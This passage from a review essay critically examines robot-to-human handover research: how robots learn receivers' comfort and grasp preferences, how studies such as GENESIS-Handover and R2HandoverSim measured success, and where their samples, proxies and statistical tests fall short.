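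Bestick and colleagues' robot similarly learned about comfort from grasps, but here sensors record the arm's actual posture. A failed reach is also informative, because the robot can compare how far the person got with what each guess predicted.

The method estimated the severities accurately in a test with one healthy 32-year-old man, who wore a harness to restrict his elbow. It requires the person to stand still and move only their arm, so someone who normally leans forward to spare a stiff shoulder could not do so during the test. The estimate also describes what the person can do rather than what they prefer. They may be able to raise their arm to a certain height but find it painful, so a robot could offer the mug within their limits but at a height they would rather avoid.

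### Studies with older and disabled people

People who imitate an impairment can test whether a robot stays within the limits of a person's joint movement, but they haven't spent years learning to manage with those limits. Few experiments have compared ways of delivering an object to people with that experience.

According to *Placing Objects on Table Is Preferred over Direct Handovers*, a 2025 paper, only two earlier user experiments had compared handing people an object with putting it on a table. They appeared 15 years apart, and both involved people with specific needs. Participants in the earlier experiment were evenly divided, while most in the later one preferred the table because it made the object easier to find. In both experiments, table deliveries succeeded more often than direct handovers.

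People who can't see the object may have particular trouble finding it. Li and colleagues tested their robot on blindfolded people and had to give spoken directions to anyone whose hand strayed out of the robot's range. A robot that learns only how to hold out an object would never learn that some people don't want it held out.

*Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* (2025) covers help from robots more generally. Participants liked the idea of a robot arm that could fetch and deliver things, and one called it "an extra hand". This suggests that they would welcome deliveries, but it doesn't show how they would want to receive them.

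In *Designing for Difference* (2025), 112 people judged scenes in which a robot worked with an older person. They rated scenes with a handover higher than scenes without one (54.7 against 48.0), a large difference relative to the spread of the ratings. But they were judging how the robot treated someone else. Onlookers may find a handover considerate when the older person would rather pick the object up from a table.

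Older people can take part in physical experiments. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a study with 18 residents of an independent living community, aged 74 to 90, in an empty apartment there. Only two had any experience with autonomous robots. Researchers could use a similar setting to repeat Ardón and colleagues' survey with real objects.

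### When the giver is comfortable and the receiver is not

Even two people without impairments can want different things from the same handover. *Studying How Object Handoff Orientations Relate to Subject Preferences on Handover* describes an experiment on this in which 32 people formed 96 different pairs and handled 204 objects. Each person belonged to six pairs on average, so the pairs are not independent, but researchers can check whether a person was hard to please in general or only with a particular partner.

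An earlier poster on the project, *Using Multi-Modal Data to Enable Learning-Based Awareness of Human Grasp Preferences* (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2022), describes sessions of 16 handovers with objects from 17 categories. After each handover, both people rated their comfort and answered yes or no when asked whether they agreed on the location. They then swapped roles, and the receiver demonstrated the handover they would have preferred. The researchers compared the ratings with how closely the object's orientation matched in the two handovers.

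The demonstration is useful because it can show what would have been better, whereas a low rating shows only that something was wrong. But the receiver has to demonstrate from the giver's position, where they feel the strain of holding the object out instead of the strain of taking it. The person with the locked wrist might not even be able to turn the mug to the angle they would like to receive it at.

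The same group later recorded a separate, larger set of 2,720 handovers. In *Markerless Multimodal Human-Object-Human Handover Dataset with Large Object Count*, Wiederhold, Megyeri and colleagues (2023) had 20 pairs of people pass each other 136 objects across a table. After each handover, the giver and receiver separately rated their own comfort from 1 ("not comfortable at all") to 7 ("a perfect handover").

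The correlation between givers' and receivers' ratings was 0.38. The researchers call this high, but givers' ratings account for only about 14% of the variation in receivers' ratings.

Givers and receivers may still have agreed about most handovers. Both sets of ratings were skewed towards the comfortable end of the scale, and when many ratings are close together, small differences in how people use the scale can lower the correlation. A low rating from one person doesn't show that the two wanted incompatible things, because both might have preferred a different orientation that neither thought of.

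Whether a natural handover suits the receiver also depends on the object. Chan, Pan and colleagues (2019) published recordings of 20 people handing over 20 objects in three ways: naturally, to suit the giver, and to suit the receiver. Their analysis, *Characterization of handover orientations used by humans*, found that for some objects the natural orientation was not the one that suited the receiver. A robot that copies natural handovers of those objects would also copy whatever the givers did for their own convenience.

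That would be a pointless compromise, since a robot has no comfort to protect. It may be able to hold a pan by the hot end, or keep its wrist at an angle a person would find painful. Designers could train it only on handovers that receivers rated highly, or that people performed to suit the receiver. But even these recordings include only positions a human giver could manage. They also can't show how receivers would react to a metal gripper that covers a different part of the object and lets go differently.

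The ratings also leave out many receivers. The 40 people Wiederhold and colleagues recorded had an average age of 25, and 34 were men. The recruitment message in the dataset's supplement, *HOH* (2023), asked for people with no upper-limb disability or injury that interferes with grasping and lifting. A receiver with a flexible wrist can take a badly turned mug and give it a 5, so a robot trained on these ratings could not learn that someone else cannot take the mug at that angle.

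## Replacing the person's answer with a model of the person

When a robot hands a new object to a new person, it has no examples, ratings or earlier grasps from that person to learn from. Some researchers instead have the robot predict how a person would grasp the object or move their hand, and treat the prediction as what the person wants. This saves the person dozens of practice handovers, but the prediction is only a proxy, and researchers have mostly checked it against what other people did.

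### Maps of where hands touch an object

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContactHandover*, used contact maps, which show where people's hands touch an object, as a proxy for how they prefer to receive it. The maps came from ContactDB, a dataset for which a thermal camera recorded where 50 people had touched each of 27 household objects. A neural network learned to predict a map from an object's shape. The robot then scored each grasp it could use:

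score = 0.5 × confidence in the grasp − 0.5 × share of the predicted contact points that the gripper blocks

Suppose the robot is 80% confident of a grasp on a pan's handle, but the grasp would block 60% of the contact points. That grasp scores 0.1. A grasp on the rim with 50% confidence that blocks 10% of the points scores 0.2, so the robot takes the pan by the rim. It then offers the pan at a place that is easy on the person's arm and turns the contact points towards their eyes.

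Wang and colleagues counted a handover as successful if the receiver could see more than half of the contact points and reach more than half. In simulation, 68.5% of handovers succeeded, compared with 50% when the robot optimised only the handover location. No people took part, and the researchers calculated success from ContactDB maps of the same 27 objects they had used to train the network, so the figure measures how well the robot left room for the hands in that dataset.

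The maps also show how people hold objects to use them, which may differ from how they take them from a robot. People use binoculars with both hands but tend to receive them with one hand, so the researchers had the robot turn only the largest cluster of contact points towards the person. They also acknowledge that a map based on shape can't show whether a mug is full and has to stay upright.

The contact-map method did less well with real people. In the *R2HandoverSim* study, 30 people took objects from a robot that used four different methods. The contact-map method's success rate fell from 66.2% in the benchmark's simulation to 56.7% on the real robot, which moved it from second place to last. The other three methods all did better on the real robot than in simulation. About two percentage points of the drop in success rate come from a harder mix of objects in the physical test. The researchers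 attribute the drop to camera noise and calibration errors, which can lead the gripper to cover part of the area the person needs.

### Generating several possible grasps

People often hold the same object in different ways. They may grip a claw hammer one way to drive in a nail and another way to pull one out, so a robot that predicts a single grasp will sometimes be wrong. Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, present a system called GENESIS-Handover that predicts several grasps and chooses one by looking at the person's hand. It works in six steps:

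1. The robot takes a picture of the object with a depth camera, and someone tells it the object's name and the task, such as "screwdriver, screw".
2. A language model describes different ways to grasp the object for that task.
3. An image generator turns each description into a picture of a hand using the object.
4. Software estimates the hand's posture in each picture and works out where the real object would sit in that hand.
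5. When the handover begins, the robot observes the person's hand and picks the picture with the most similar hand posture.
6. The robot holds out the object so that it would sit in the person's hand as it does in that picture, and adjusts if the hand moves.

To compare two hands, the software measures the position of each joint from the wrist:

difference = the sum, over all joints, of (distance between the joint's position in the person's hand and in the picture)²

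This formula compares only the hand's posture, not its position on the object. Someone can grip a hammer at different points along the handle to hit harder or more precisely, with almost the same hand posture. When the researchers grouped ten generated hammer grasps, they found 1.35 groups on average using posture alone and 2.81 when they also considered where the hand was on the hammer. A person's hand posture therefore often doesn't show which part of the handle they want.

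The robot chooses once and keeps that choice so that its movement stays smooth and predictable. Recordings suggest this is reasonable for most objects, since people's hand posture usually changed little between the start of the handover and the grasp. The mug was harder. In one example, the person's hand first looked ready to wrap around the mug, but the person then took it by the handle.

Scheidemann and colleagues also used the recordings to test how well the software chose among ten generated grasps. They counted a choice as correct if it was the closest of the ten to the grasp the person finally used. The software was right 75% of the time for the hammer but never for the mug. But as with the grasps that Bestick and colleagues recorded, the final grasp depends partly on how the robot held out the object, so it may not be the one the person wanted.

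The generated grasps were mostly realistic. The researchers compared them with recorded human grasps of 12 objects from the ContactPose dataset, and a typical generated grasp was within 15 mm of a real one. But the pictures didn't show some of the ways people hold apples, cups and wine glasses. The published prompts also specify only right hands, and the system doesn't adapt the pictures to someone with a stiff wrist or a weak grip. The closest picture may therefore show a grasp that the person can't use.

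### Sixteen perfect handovers against six

Twelve people took a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush from a four-legged robot with an arm, and used each object immediately. They did this once with GENESIS-Handover and once with AFT-Handover, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that predicts one average grasp area for each task. This gave 60 handovers per method. The researchers watched videos of the handovers, without knowing which method the robot had used, and classified how much each person had to adjust before starting the task.

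| Adjustment needed | GENESIS-Handover | AFT-Handover |
|---|---|---|
| None ("perfect") | 16 | 6 |
| Small, such as shifting the object in the hand | 30 | 28 |
| Big, such as changing the grasp | 11 | 21 |
| Failure, such as a drop or a two-handed regrasp | 3 | 5 |

A simple test comparing 16 perfect handovers with 6 gives p=.03, but it treats the handovers as independent, even though each person contributed five to each total.

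Ten of the 12 participants thought GENESIS-Handover understood the task better (p=.039). Scheidemann and colleagues in one place call this an 83.3% improvement in perceived understanding, but 83.3% is the share of participants who gave that answer. When participants rated the robot's understanding separately for each object, their ratings did not differ significantly between the methods.

Eight of the 12 participants preferred GENESIS-Handover overall. If people were equally likely to prefer either method, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time. All eight thought GENESIS-Handover understood the task better, as did two participants who preferred the other method.

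The study also doesn't show which part of the system made the handovers better. The researchers limited the system to two generated grasps to save computing time. The robot could see the person's hand at the start of only 37 of 85 handovers, a total that includes 25 by people who tried only GENESIS-Handover. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from better predictions of how people generally hold each object, and little from matching those predictions to the individual. Testing a version that generates only one grasp would help separate these two effects.

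### Why preference rose less than quality

Scheidemann and colleagues suggest that people adapt to a robot without noticing during a short trial, and that the robot's novelty may also affect their answers. They expect the extra adjustments to bother people more in long, repetitive work. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking people which method they prefer after five handovers and again after a hundred.

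The gap may also be partly due to chance, because 12 answers measure preference very imprecisely. The result is consistent with anywhere from 35% to 90% of people preferring GENESIS-Handover. Even if 75% of people preferred it, a study of this size would find a significant preference only 39% of the time. The videos provided 60 classifications per method, while the preference question provided one answer per person.

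The improvement was also small from a participant's point of view. On average, a person had 1.3 perfect handovers out of five with GENESIS-Handover and 0.5 with the other method, so someone comparing the two robots had to notice about one extra handover in which they didn't need to adjust anything.

Participants may have cared more about things that were the same in both methods. About three-quarters of the people who used GENESIS-Handover complained that the robot was slow to move or react, and as many were unsure when it would let go. Turning the paintbrush the right way doesn't fix either problem.

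Finally, the amount of adjustment is itself a proxy. People may hardly notice turning a ladle slightly in their hand, even though having to do so makes the handover imperfect. Participants found the paintbrush significantly easier to use immediately with GENESIS-Handover (p=.039), and the evidence for the hammer was weaker (p=.071). They reported no meaningful difference for the mug, the ladle or the screwdriver. With five objects, there is a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if the methods are equally good.

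A robot can predict a person's grasp correctly and still be wrong about what the person wants. GENESIS-Handover left a mug's handle free but sometimes offered the mug upside down, which one participant took as a sign that the robot didn't understand the task. Cakmak and colleagues' planner made the same mistake in 2011, as did the system in *LLM-Handover* (2025), which uses a language model to work out how to hand over an object for a given task. In the *LLM-Handover* user study, people had to change their grip on the mug more often than with a rival method. All three systems made the handle easy to grasp but had no rule that a mug should be upright.

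### Asking aloud for an object

A robot can also combine predictions with what people tell it. Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, built a system that uses speech and gaze. The person sees the robot's view of a table on a screen, looks at an object and asks for it aloud. The researchers used gaze instead of pointing because they expected pointing to be too imprecise for distant objects. In cluttered scenes, often with several similar objects, the system picked the right one 96% of the time, compared with 83% using gaze alone and 48% using speech alone.

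The person can also say which part of the object they or the robot should hold. If they don't, the software predicts how a human hand would grasp the object and favours robot grasps that are far from that hand and approach from a different direction. Chen and colleagues tested this on two objects in each of 50 scenes:

| What the person specifies | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
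| The part the robot should hold | The robot grips that part | 92% |
| The part they want to hold | The robot grips another part | 92% |
| Neither | The robot leaves the usual grasping area free | 76% |

The two 92% figures measure how often the robot followed an instruction. The 76% figure measures how often it avoided blocking the area that people in earlier studies had usually held. Handing over a mug with the handle free would count as a success even if the person wanted to take it by the rim. The researchers could have measured how well the system infers preferences by having it predict where a person wanted to hold the object, then asking the person.

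At least for this system, having the person name a part was also faster than predicting their hand, and it left less uncertainty. A full run took about 43 seconds when the person named a part and 55 seconds when the system had to make a prediction.

Ten people then used the whole system, each requesting two objects from each of three scenes. In a questionnaire, they rated whether the robot had chosen the right object, gripped the desired part, handed the object over successfully, left enough room for their hand and worked fast enough. The average ratings were above 4, presumably out of 5, for everything except speed. The study didn't compare the system with another method, and the averages don't separate requests that named a part from those that didn't. The ratings therefore show that people were satisfied with the system, but not that it had correctly inferred what they left unsaid.

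### Training a robot with simulated givers

A robot can also train with a model of a person. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained a simulated robot to receive objects from simulated human givers, and tested whether more realistic givers produced better robots. From the 8,672 handovers that Khanna and colleagues had recorded, they kept 1,281 giver movements from 12 pairs after selecting the relevant movements, leaving out a pair with a left-handed participant and cleaning the data.

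They built six models of the giver's hand:

- The minimum-jerk model moves the hand smoothly in a straight line.
- The elliptical model moves it along part of an ellipse.
- The movement-primitive model produces paths with shapes learned from the recordings.
- A simple neural network predicts the hand's next small movement from the recent positions of both hands.
- A mixture network does the same but predicts several possible movements with their probabilities.
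- An attention network learns how the recent positions relate to each other before it predicts the next movement.

The three networks react to the robot's hand, while the other three models follow their path whatever the robot does.

Jiang and colleagues scored realism in several ways. The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of the simulated movements with those of the real ones. Density measures how closely the simulated movements cluster around real ones, and coverage is the share of real movements that have a simulated one nearby. The researchers also compared the distributions of six features, including speed, smoothness and curvature, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

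They then trained a robot with each giver by reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error. The robot received this reward at each step:

reward = 10 × reduction in the distance between the two hands + 10 if the robot reaches the giver's hand

Reaching the hand meant coming within 20 cm of it. If the hands start 1 metre apart, a successful robot earns a total of about 18.

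The researchers built the training givers from six pairs and a second set of six test givers from the other six pairs. They tested every robot with all six test givers and averaged its rewards. To judge a realism measure, they looked at the robot trained with the giver that the measure ranked first:

regret = (best robot's average − this robot's average) ÷ (best robot's average − worst robot's average)

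A regret of 0 means the measure picked the giver that produced the best robot, and 1 means it picked the one that produced the worst. If the best robot averages 18, the worst 10 and the one produced by the chosen giver 16, the regret is 0.25.

| Realism measure | Giver ranked first | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | Movement primitive | 1.00 |
| KL divergence, average of six features | Movement primitive | 1.00 |
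| KL divergence, speed | Movement primitive | 1.00 |
| KL divergence, smoothness | Attention network | 0.02 |
| KL divergence, curvature | Mixture network | 0.00 |
| Density, using the main directions of variation | Elliptical | 0.07 |

The giver that was most realistic by the Fréchet distance and the average KL divergence produced the worst of the six robots. The mixture network produced the best, despite having the second-worst average KL divergence. But a realistic giver could still produce a good robot. The movement-primitive and attention givers looked most human to the researchers, and the attention giver produced a robot almost as good as the best.

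Density picked good givers in every version of the handover test, but it did much worse in most of the versions of a highway-driving test that used features learned by a neural network. Jiang and colleagues conclude that none of the measures reliably identifies the best training partner across tasks.

Whether the givers react to the robot doesn't fully explain the results either. The two networks in the table react and produced good robots, but the elliptical giver also produced good robots without reacting.

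The researchers' test may have counted against the realistic giver. Each robot's score is an equally weighted average over six test givers, so five-sixths of it comes from types of giver the robot didn't train with. A robot that had adapted well to realistic movements could lose points for handling straight-line movements badly. This can't be the whole explanation, because some robots did better with a type of giver they hadn't trained with than the robot that had trained with it.

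Regret also shows only where a robot falls between the best and worst of the six. The worst robot would have a regret of 1.00 whether it usually failed or did only slightly worse than the others.

The experiment doesn't show which robot people would prefer to hand things to. No people took part in the tests, and both hands were points moving through space, with no fingers, weight or grip. The total reward depends only on the distance between the hands at the start and end and on the bonus for arriving. A robot that lunges at the giver's hand therefore scores as well as one that reaches for it gently. A more realistic giver wouldn't change that unless the reward also included how the giver felt about the robot's approach.

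## What the studies have in common and where they differ

The robots in the main experiments learned from very different evidence, ranging from the grips five people chose to the survey answers of 259 people. The researchers also used very different tests of whether the learning had worked.

| Study | What the robot learned | Signal | People | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
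| Cakmak and colleagues | How to hold out five objects | Good and bad poses set on a screen | 10 teachers, 10 testers | Testers compared learned and planned deliveries |
| Bestick and colleagues | Comfortable arm postures | Which grip each person took | 5 | Predictions of later grips |
| Huang and colleagues | When to bring the next item | Recordings of human pairs | 8 pairs recorded, 24 testers | Team speed and testers' ratings |
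| *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* | When to let go | Forces between human pairs | 13 pairs recorded, 20 testers | Testers ranked three release methods |
| Kupcsik and colleagues | Stiffness and release | Ratings and comparisons | A few | The robot's own estimate of the reward |
| Kim and colleagues | Stiffness, damping, forecasting and release | 20 comparisons | Unidentified teachers, 8 testers | Testers compared tuned and random settings |
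| Gupte and colleagues | Speed, position and release force | Choices between two handovers | 30 | Timings, questionnaires and a recognition test |
| Lagomarsino and colleagues | Orientation, distance and speed | Reaction time, attention, posture and robot energy | 12 | Match with people's stated preferences |
| Ardón and colleagues | Handovers for each level of arm mobility | Choices among three clips | 259 | How often a model reproduced the expected choices |
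| *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* | When to approach, reach and withdraw | A human operator's decisions | 20 testers | Match with the operator, plus ratings |
| Scheidemann and colleagues | How to turn an object for use | Generated pictures of hands | 12 testers | Grip adjustments on video, and preference |

### Does the signal track what the person wants?

Signals were often misleading when the people who gave them never experienced the handover. HERB's teachers couldn't feel how far they would have to stretch, and recordings of human givers show what the givers did, whether or not the receivers liked it. The survey by Ardón and colleagues may have a similar problem. One person in the group with the least arm mobility said they were their sister's main carer and that the robot could be useful for her, so they may have been guessing what she would find comfortable.

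Bodily signals come from the person who takes the object, but factors other than comfort also affect them. Lagomarsino and colleagues asked participants whether the robot's movements at the end of the experiment met their preferences, and the average answer was 3.58 out of 5. Nobody answered the same question about an untrained robot, so it is hard to tell how much the learning contributed to that score.

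The studies that asked people about handovers they had just felt did better on this question. In *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) went further and let 48 people choose the settings themselves. A robot arm on an overhead rail approached each person, who set its speed and stopping distance with two sliders and repeated the approach until it felt as comfortable as possible. They did this for nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife, and three times with an empty gripper. The speed and distance they chose varied linearly with how dangerous people consider the object.

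Sliders work well for speed and distance, which people can easily picture, but less well for settings such as stiffness. Gupte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people set a robot's values with sliders and said they needed an easier way. People can choose between two handovers without understanding the numbers behind them.

### Does the robot's own offer limit what it can learn?

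Bestick and colleagues' passive robot is the clearest failure, because it kept offering the lock, which gave people little chance to show how they differed. A narrow range of settings also limits how much people can show their differences. In Gupte and colleagues' study, many of the people who tuned the release force wanted less than the minimum setting. The speed slider used by Oechsner and colleagues ran from 44 to 76 cm per second, so someone who wanted 30 would have had to choose 44. Their distance slider was much less restrictive, with a range of 0 to 120 cm.

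Researchers can count how many people finish at the end of a range. If many do, the range is probably too narrow. In Gupte and colleagues' study, the participants who had tuned settings to the extremes were also the best at recognising their own handover afterwards. They may have had the strongest preferences, or "as fast as possible" may be easier to remember than a speed in the middle.

The object being handed over matters too. On a danger scale from 0 to 100, the sponge scored 7.4, a bottle 39.3 and the chef's knife 70.8. Handovers with only bottles provide no evidence of how close people would let a robot come with a knife. In the survey by Ardón and colleagues, one person with low arm mobility wrote that they "would only be worried about dangerous objects".

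Banerjee and Banerjee largely avoided the problem, because their receivers could demonstrate an orientation that the giver had never offered.

### Is the result personal or an average?

HERB, the dish-rack robot, the crafting robot and Kim and colleagues' robot each used one set of learned values or rules for everyone. Ardón and colleagues distinguished four groups, which helped the people with the least mobility most. Oechsner and colleagues adapt the approach to the object's average danger rating, so a professional cook and someone who is afraid of knives would get the same approach. The researchers suggest using their results as a starting point, which seems a sensible use of an average.

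Three groups learned settings for individuals: Bestick and colleagues, Gupte and colleagues, and Lagomarsino and colleagues. Only Gupte and colleagues tested whether people could tell their own settings from similar ones. Participants were right an average of 3.19 times out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. With 30 people and a standard deviation of 0.92, guessing would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 experiments. People could recognise their own handover to some extent, though they didn't necessarily prefer it.

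It would also help to have each person tune the robot twice. If one person's two settings differ as much as the settings of two different people, the differences between people are mostly noise, and an average setting would serve everyone at least as well as a personal one.

### Is success judged by something independent?

Kupcsik and colleagues measured improvement with the same reward estimate the robot was trying to raise, so their evidence is the least independent. Ardón and colleagues tested their model against choices they had mostly generated themselves. Bestick and colleagues tested theirs on new grasps, which is a better test, but predicting grasps well doesn't necessarily make anyone more comfortable.

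Lagomarsino and colleagues compared the learned settings with people's stated preferences. They also report that trust was 17.8% higher than the average from earlier trials with 155 people, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the learning because the two groups did different experiments.

The people who tested HERB had not made the examples, and they took real objects. Huang and colleagues collected ratings as well as timings, and the proactive robot would have looked best on timings alone. Scheidemann and colleagues classified grip adjustments without knowing which method the robot had used, so their hopes for the new method could not influence the counts.

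A separate test can still mislead if it takes place in simulation. In *R2HandoverSim*, 30 people rated four handover methods from 1 to 5 after trying them on a real robot:

| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people | Comfort | Felt safety | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates a hand pose from a written instruction | 67.9% | 73.3% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Predicts where hands touch the object | 66.2% | 56.7% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
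| Predicts the receiver's hand from the object | 59.6% | 63.3% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Turns the object by a fixed rule | 51.9% | 60.0% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The contact method came second in simulation, where it touched the hand least often (in 3.6% of trials), but it got the lowest ratings for comfort and safety. With real people, it sometimes caused awkward grasps or made the object slip.

The paper concludes that success rate is a poor guide to how people feel, and that how often the gripper blocks the receiver's grasp area is a better one. Its numbers don't support the second claim. The method that predicts the receiver's hand had the highest blocking rate, 9.2% of simulated trials with the harder objects, but it came second on all three ratings.

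The four methods ranked in exactly the same order for success with real people as they did for comfort and felt safety. The simulation's predictions of comfort seem to have been wrong mainly because its predictions of which handovers would work were wrong. Four methods are too few to be sure, since two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24. People also gave their ratings just after experiencing the failures, so the ratings were bound to be related to success.

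### Forty answers from eight people

An independent test also needs enough people. Kim and colleagues had eight testers each compare tuned and random settings five times, and 29 of the 40 answers favoured the tuned settings. If 40 different people had given those answers, the two-sided p-value would be 0.006. But someone who likes a low release threshold will probably like it all five times, so their fifth answer adds much less evidence than an answer from a new person.

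A simple alternative is to give each person one vote, for whichever settings they chose more often. The paper doesn't report each person's answers, so the following ways to reach 29 are only illustrations:

| Times each person chose the tuned settings | People who favoured them | Two-sided p, one vote each |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 1, 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.73 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 0, 0 | 6 of 8 | 0.29 |
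| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.07 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 8 of 8 | 0.008 |

Even a unanimous vote would give a slightly higher p-value than the calculation with 40 independent answers.

Giving each person one vote is crude, because choosing the tuned settings three times counts as much as choosing them five times. Researchers could instead calculate each person's share of tuned choices and test whether the average differs from a half. For the last row of the table, this gives a p-value of about 0.0005, because all eight people lean the same way by similar amounts. For the second row, it gives about 0.20. The same 29 answers could therefore be strong or weak evidence, and readers would need the eight individual totals to know which.

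Another way to see the problem is to estimate how many independent answers the data are worth:

equivalent answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between a person's answers is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person always gives the same answer. Forty answers from eight people are equivalent to 40 independent answers if the correlation is 0, about 13 if it is 0.5, and 8 if it is 1. At 0.5, a 72.5% preference would have a p-value of roughly 0.10.

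Kim and colleagues averaged the comfort ratings before comparing dynamic with static delivery, to avoid inflating the result, but they didn't do the same for the preference answers. Repeated ratings are less of a problem in the *R2HandoverSim* experiment. It included 600 handovers, but each person rated each method only once, so the statistical tests are based on 30 people.

Repeating a question helps show how consistently each person answers, but measuring how much people differ from each other requires more people.

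### What reviewers say about the measures

The studies are also hard to compare because they measure different things. In their review, Ortenzi and colleagues found little uniformity in the measures, the number of objects or whether receivers had to use the object afterwards. Success rate was the most common measure of performance, although it doesn't show why a handover failed or how good a successful one was. Most experiments used a single type of object, usually shaped like a bottle or a box.

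Ortenzi and colleagues proposed a minimum set of measures for every experiment: success rate, total handover time, the time the receiver needs for the task that follows, and eight questionnaire statements. The statements cover fluency, trust and "working alliance", the sense that the person and the robot understand and share each other's goals. They left out bodily signals because these require sensors on the person and are hard to standardise.

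None of the eight statements covers whether the handover was physically comfortable or whether the person would have preferred a different one. The review suggests adding questions about preference when researchers compare methods. Such questions should be part of the minimum for a robot that is supposed to learn preferences, because it could otherwise score well on all eight statements while making people stretch further than they would like.

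Researchers have not settled on a standard since then. The crafting study did measure fluency, trust and working alliance, but according to *R2HandoverSim*, experiments still use from one object to more than 30, and measures range from success rate to indices of bodily comfort. Researchers have also interpreted the same measure, human idle time, in opposite ways.

### How preferences change with familiarity

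The proposed minimum doesn't require researchers to test people more than once, and handover researchers don't seem to have followed anyone's preferences over days or weeks. The closest evidence is about how near people let a robot come. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, invited 12 people to eight one-hour sessions over five weeks. Participants pressed a button when an approaching robot was close enough. Between measurements, they took part in other activities with the robot, such as watching television while it interrupted to serve them.

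| Week | Average preferred distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 565 mm |
| 2 | 570 mm |
| 5 | 514 mm |

The change was not quite statistically significant (p=.066). If it is real, a study that ended after the second week would have missed it. A robot that gave all three measurements equal weight would stop at 550 mm, which is 36 mm further than people wanted by the end. It would do better to give recent answers more weight.

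The task affected how close people let the robot come more than familiarity did. In the first week, a larger group of 33 people let it come as close as 489 mm when they had to examine cups on a tray, compared with about 600 mm when they only talked to it or it drove up and turned away. Preferences measured while a robot is only approaching may therefore be a poor guide to what people want when they have to take something from it.

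People who let a robot come closer don't necessarily become more comfortable with physical interaction. Koay and colleagues also asked which kind of interaction was most comfortable. When the robot controlled where it stopped, six people chose talking and four chose the physical task in the first week. By the fifth week, seven chose talking and only one the physical task. The paper reports the fifth-week split as significant (p=.034), but its test is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact test gives p=.07, as in the earlier example of seven votes out of eight.

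Koay and colleagues also suggest that the robot's appearance mattered less as people got used to it. In the first week, people let a mechanical-looking robot come closer than a humanoid one, but the gap later narrowed. Only three people saw each of the four robot designs throughout the study, so one or two unusual participants could have produced this pattern.

Changes can also happen within a single session. Khanna and colleagues saw people change how they took objects within eight planned handovers, and people in the Disney experiment gradually became more at ease with the robot. Neither result shows that people came to want different settings, because they may have learned to cope with the ones they had.

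The effects of familiarity are also hard to separate from those of the robot's learning. In the crafting study, ratings rose significantly only when a human operator controlled the robot. The researchers suggest that people were getting used to the robot and the task while the operator was adapting to each person. But ratings of the autonomous robot also tended to rise, and two similar trends can differ in significance. Comparing the two increases directly would test whether they differ.

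Oechsner and colleagues varied the order of their objects so that growing familiarity wouldn't favour any of them, but this doesn't show how familiarity changes what people want. To find out, researchers could have the same people tune a handover in the first, second and fifth weeks. Between these sessions, half would use a robot with fixed settings and half a robot that kept adapting. If both groups' choices shifted by the same amount, familiarity would be the likely cause. If only the second group's choices shifted, the robot's adaptation would probably have changed what people wanted.
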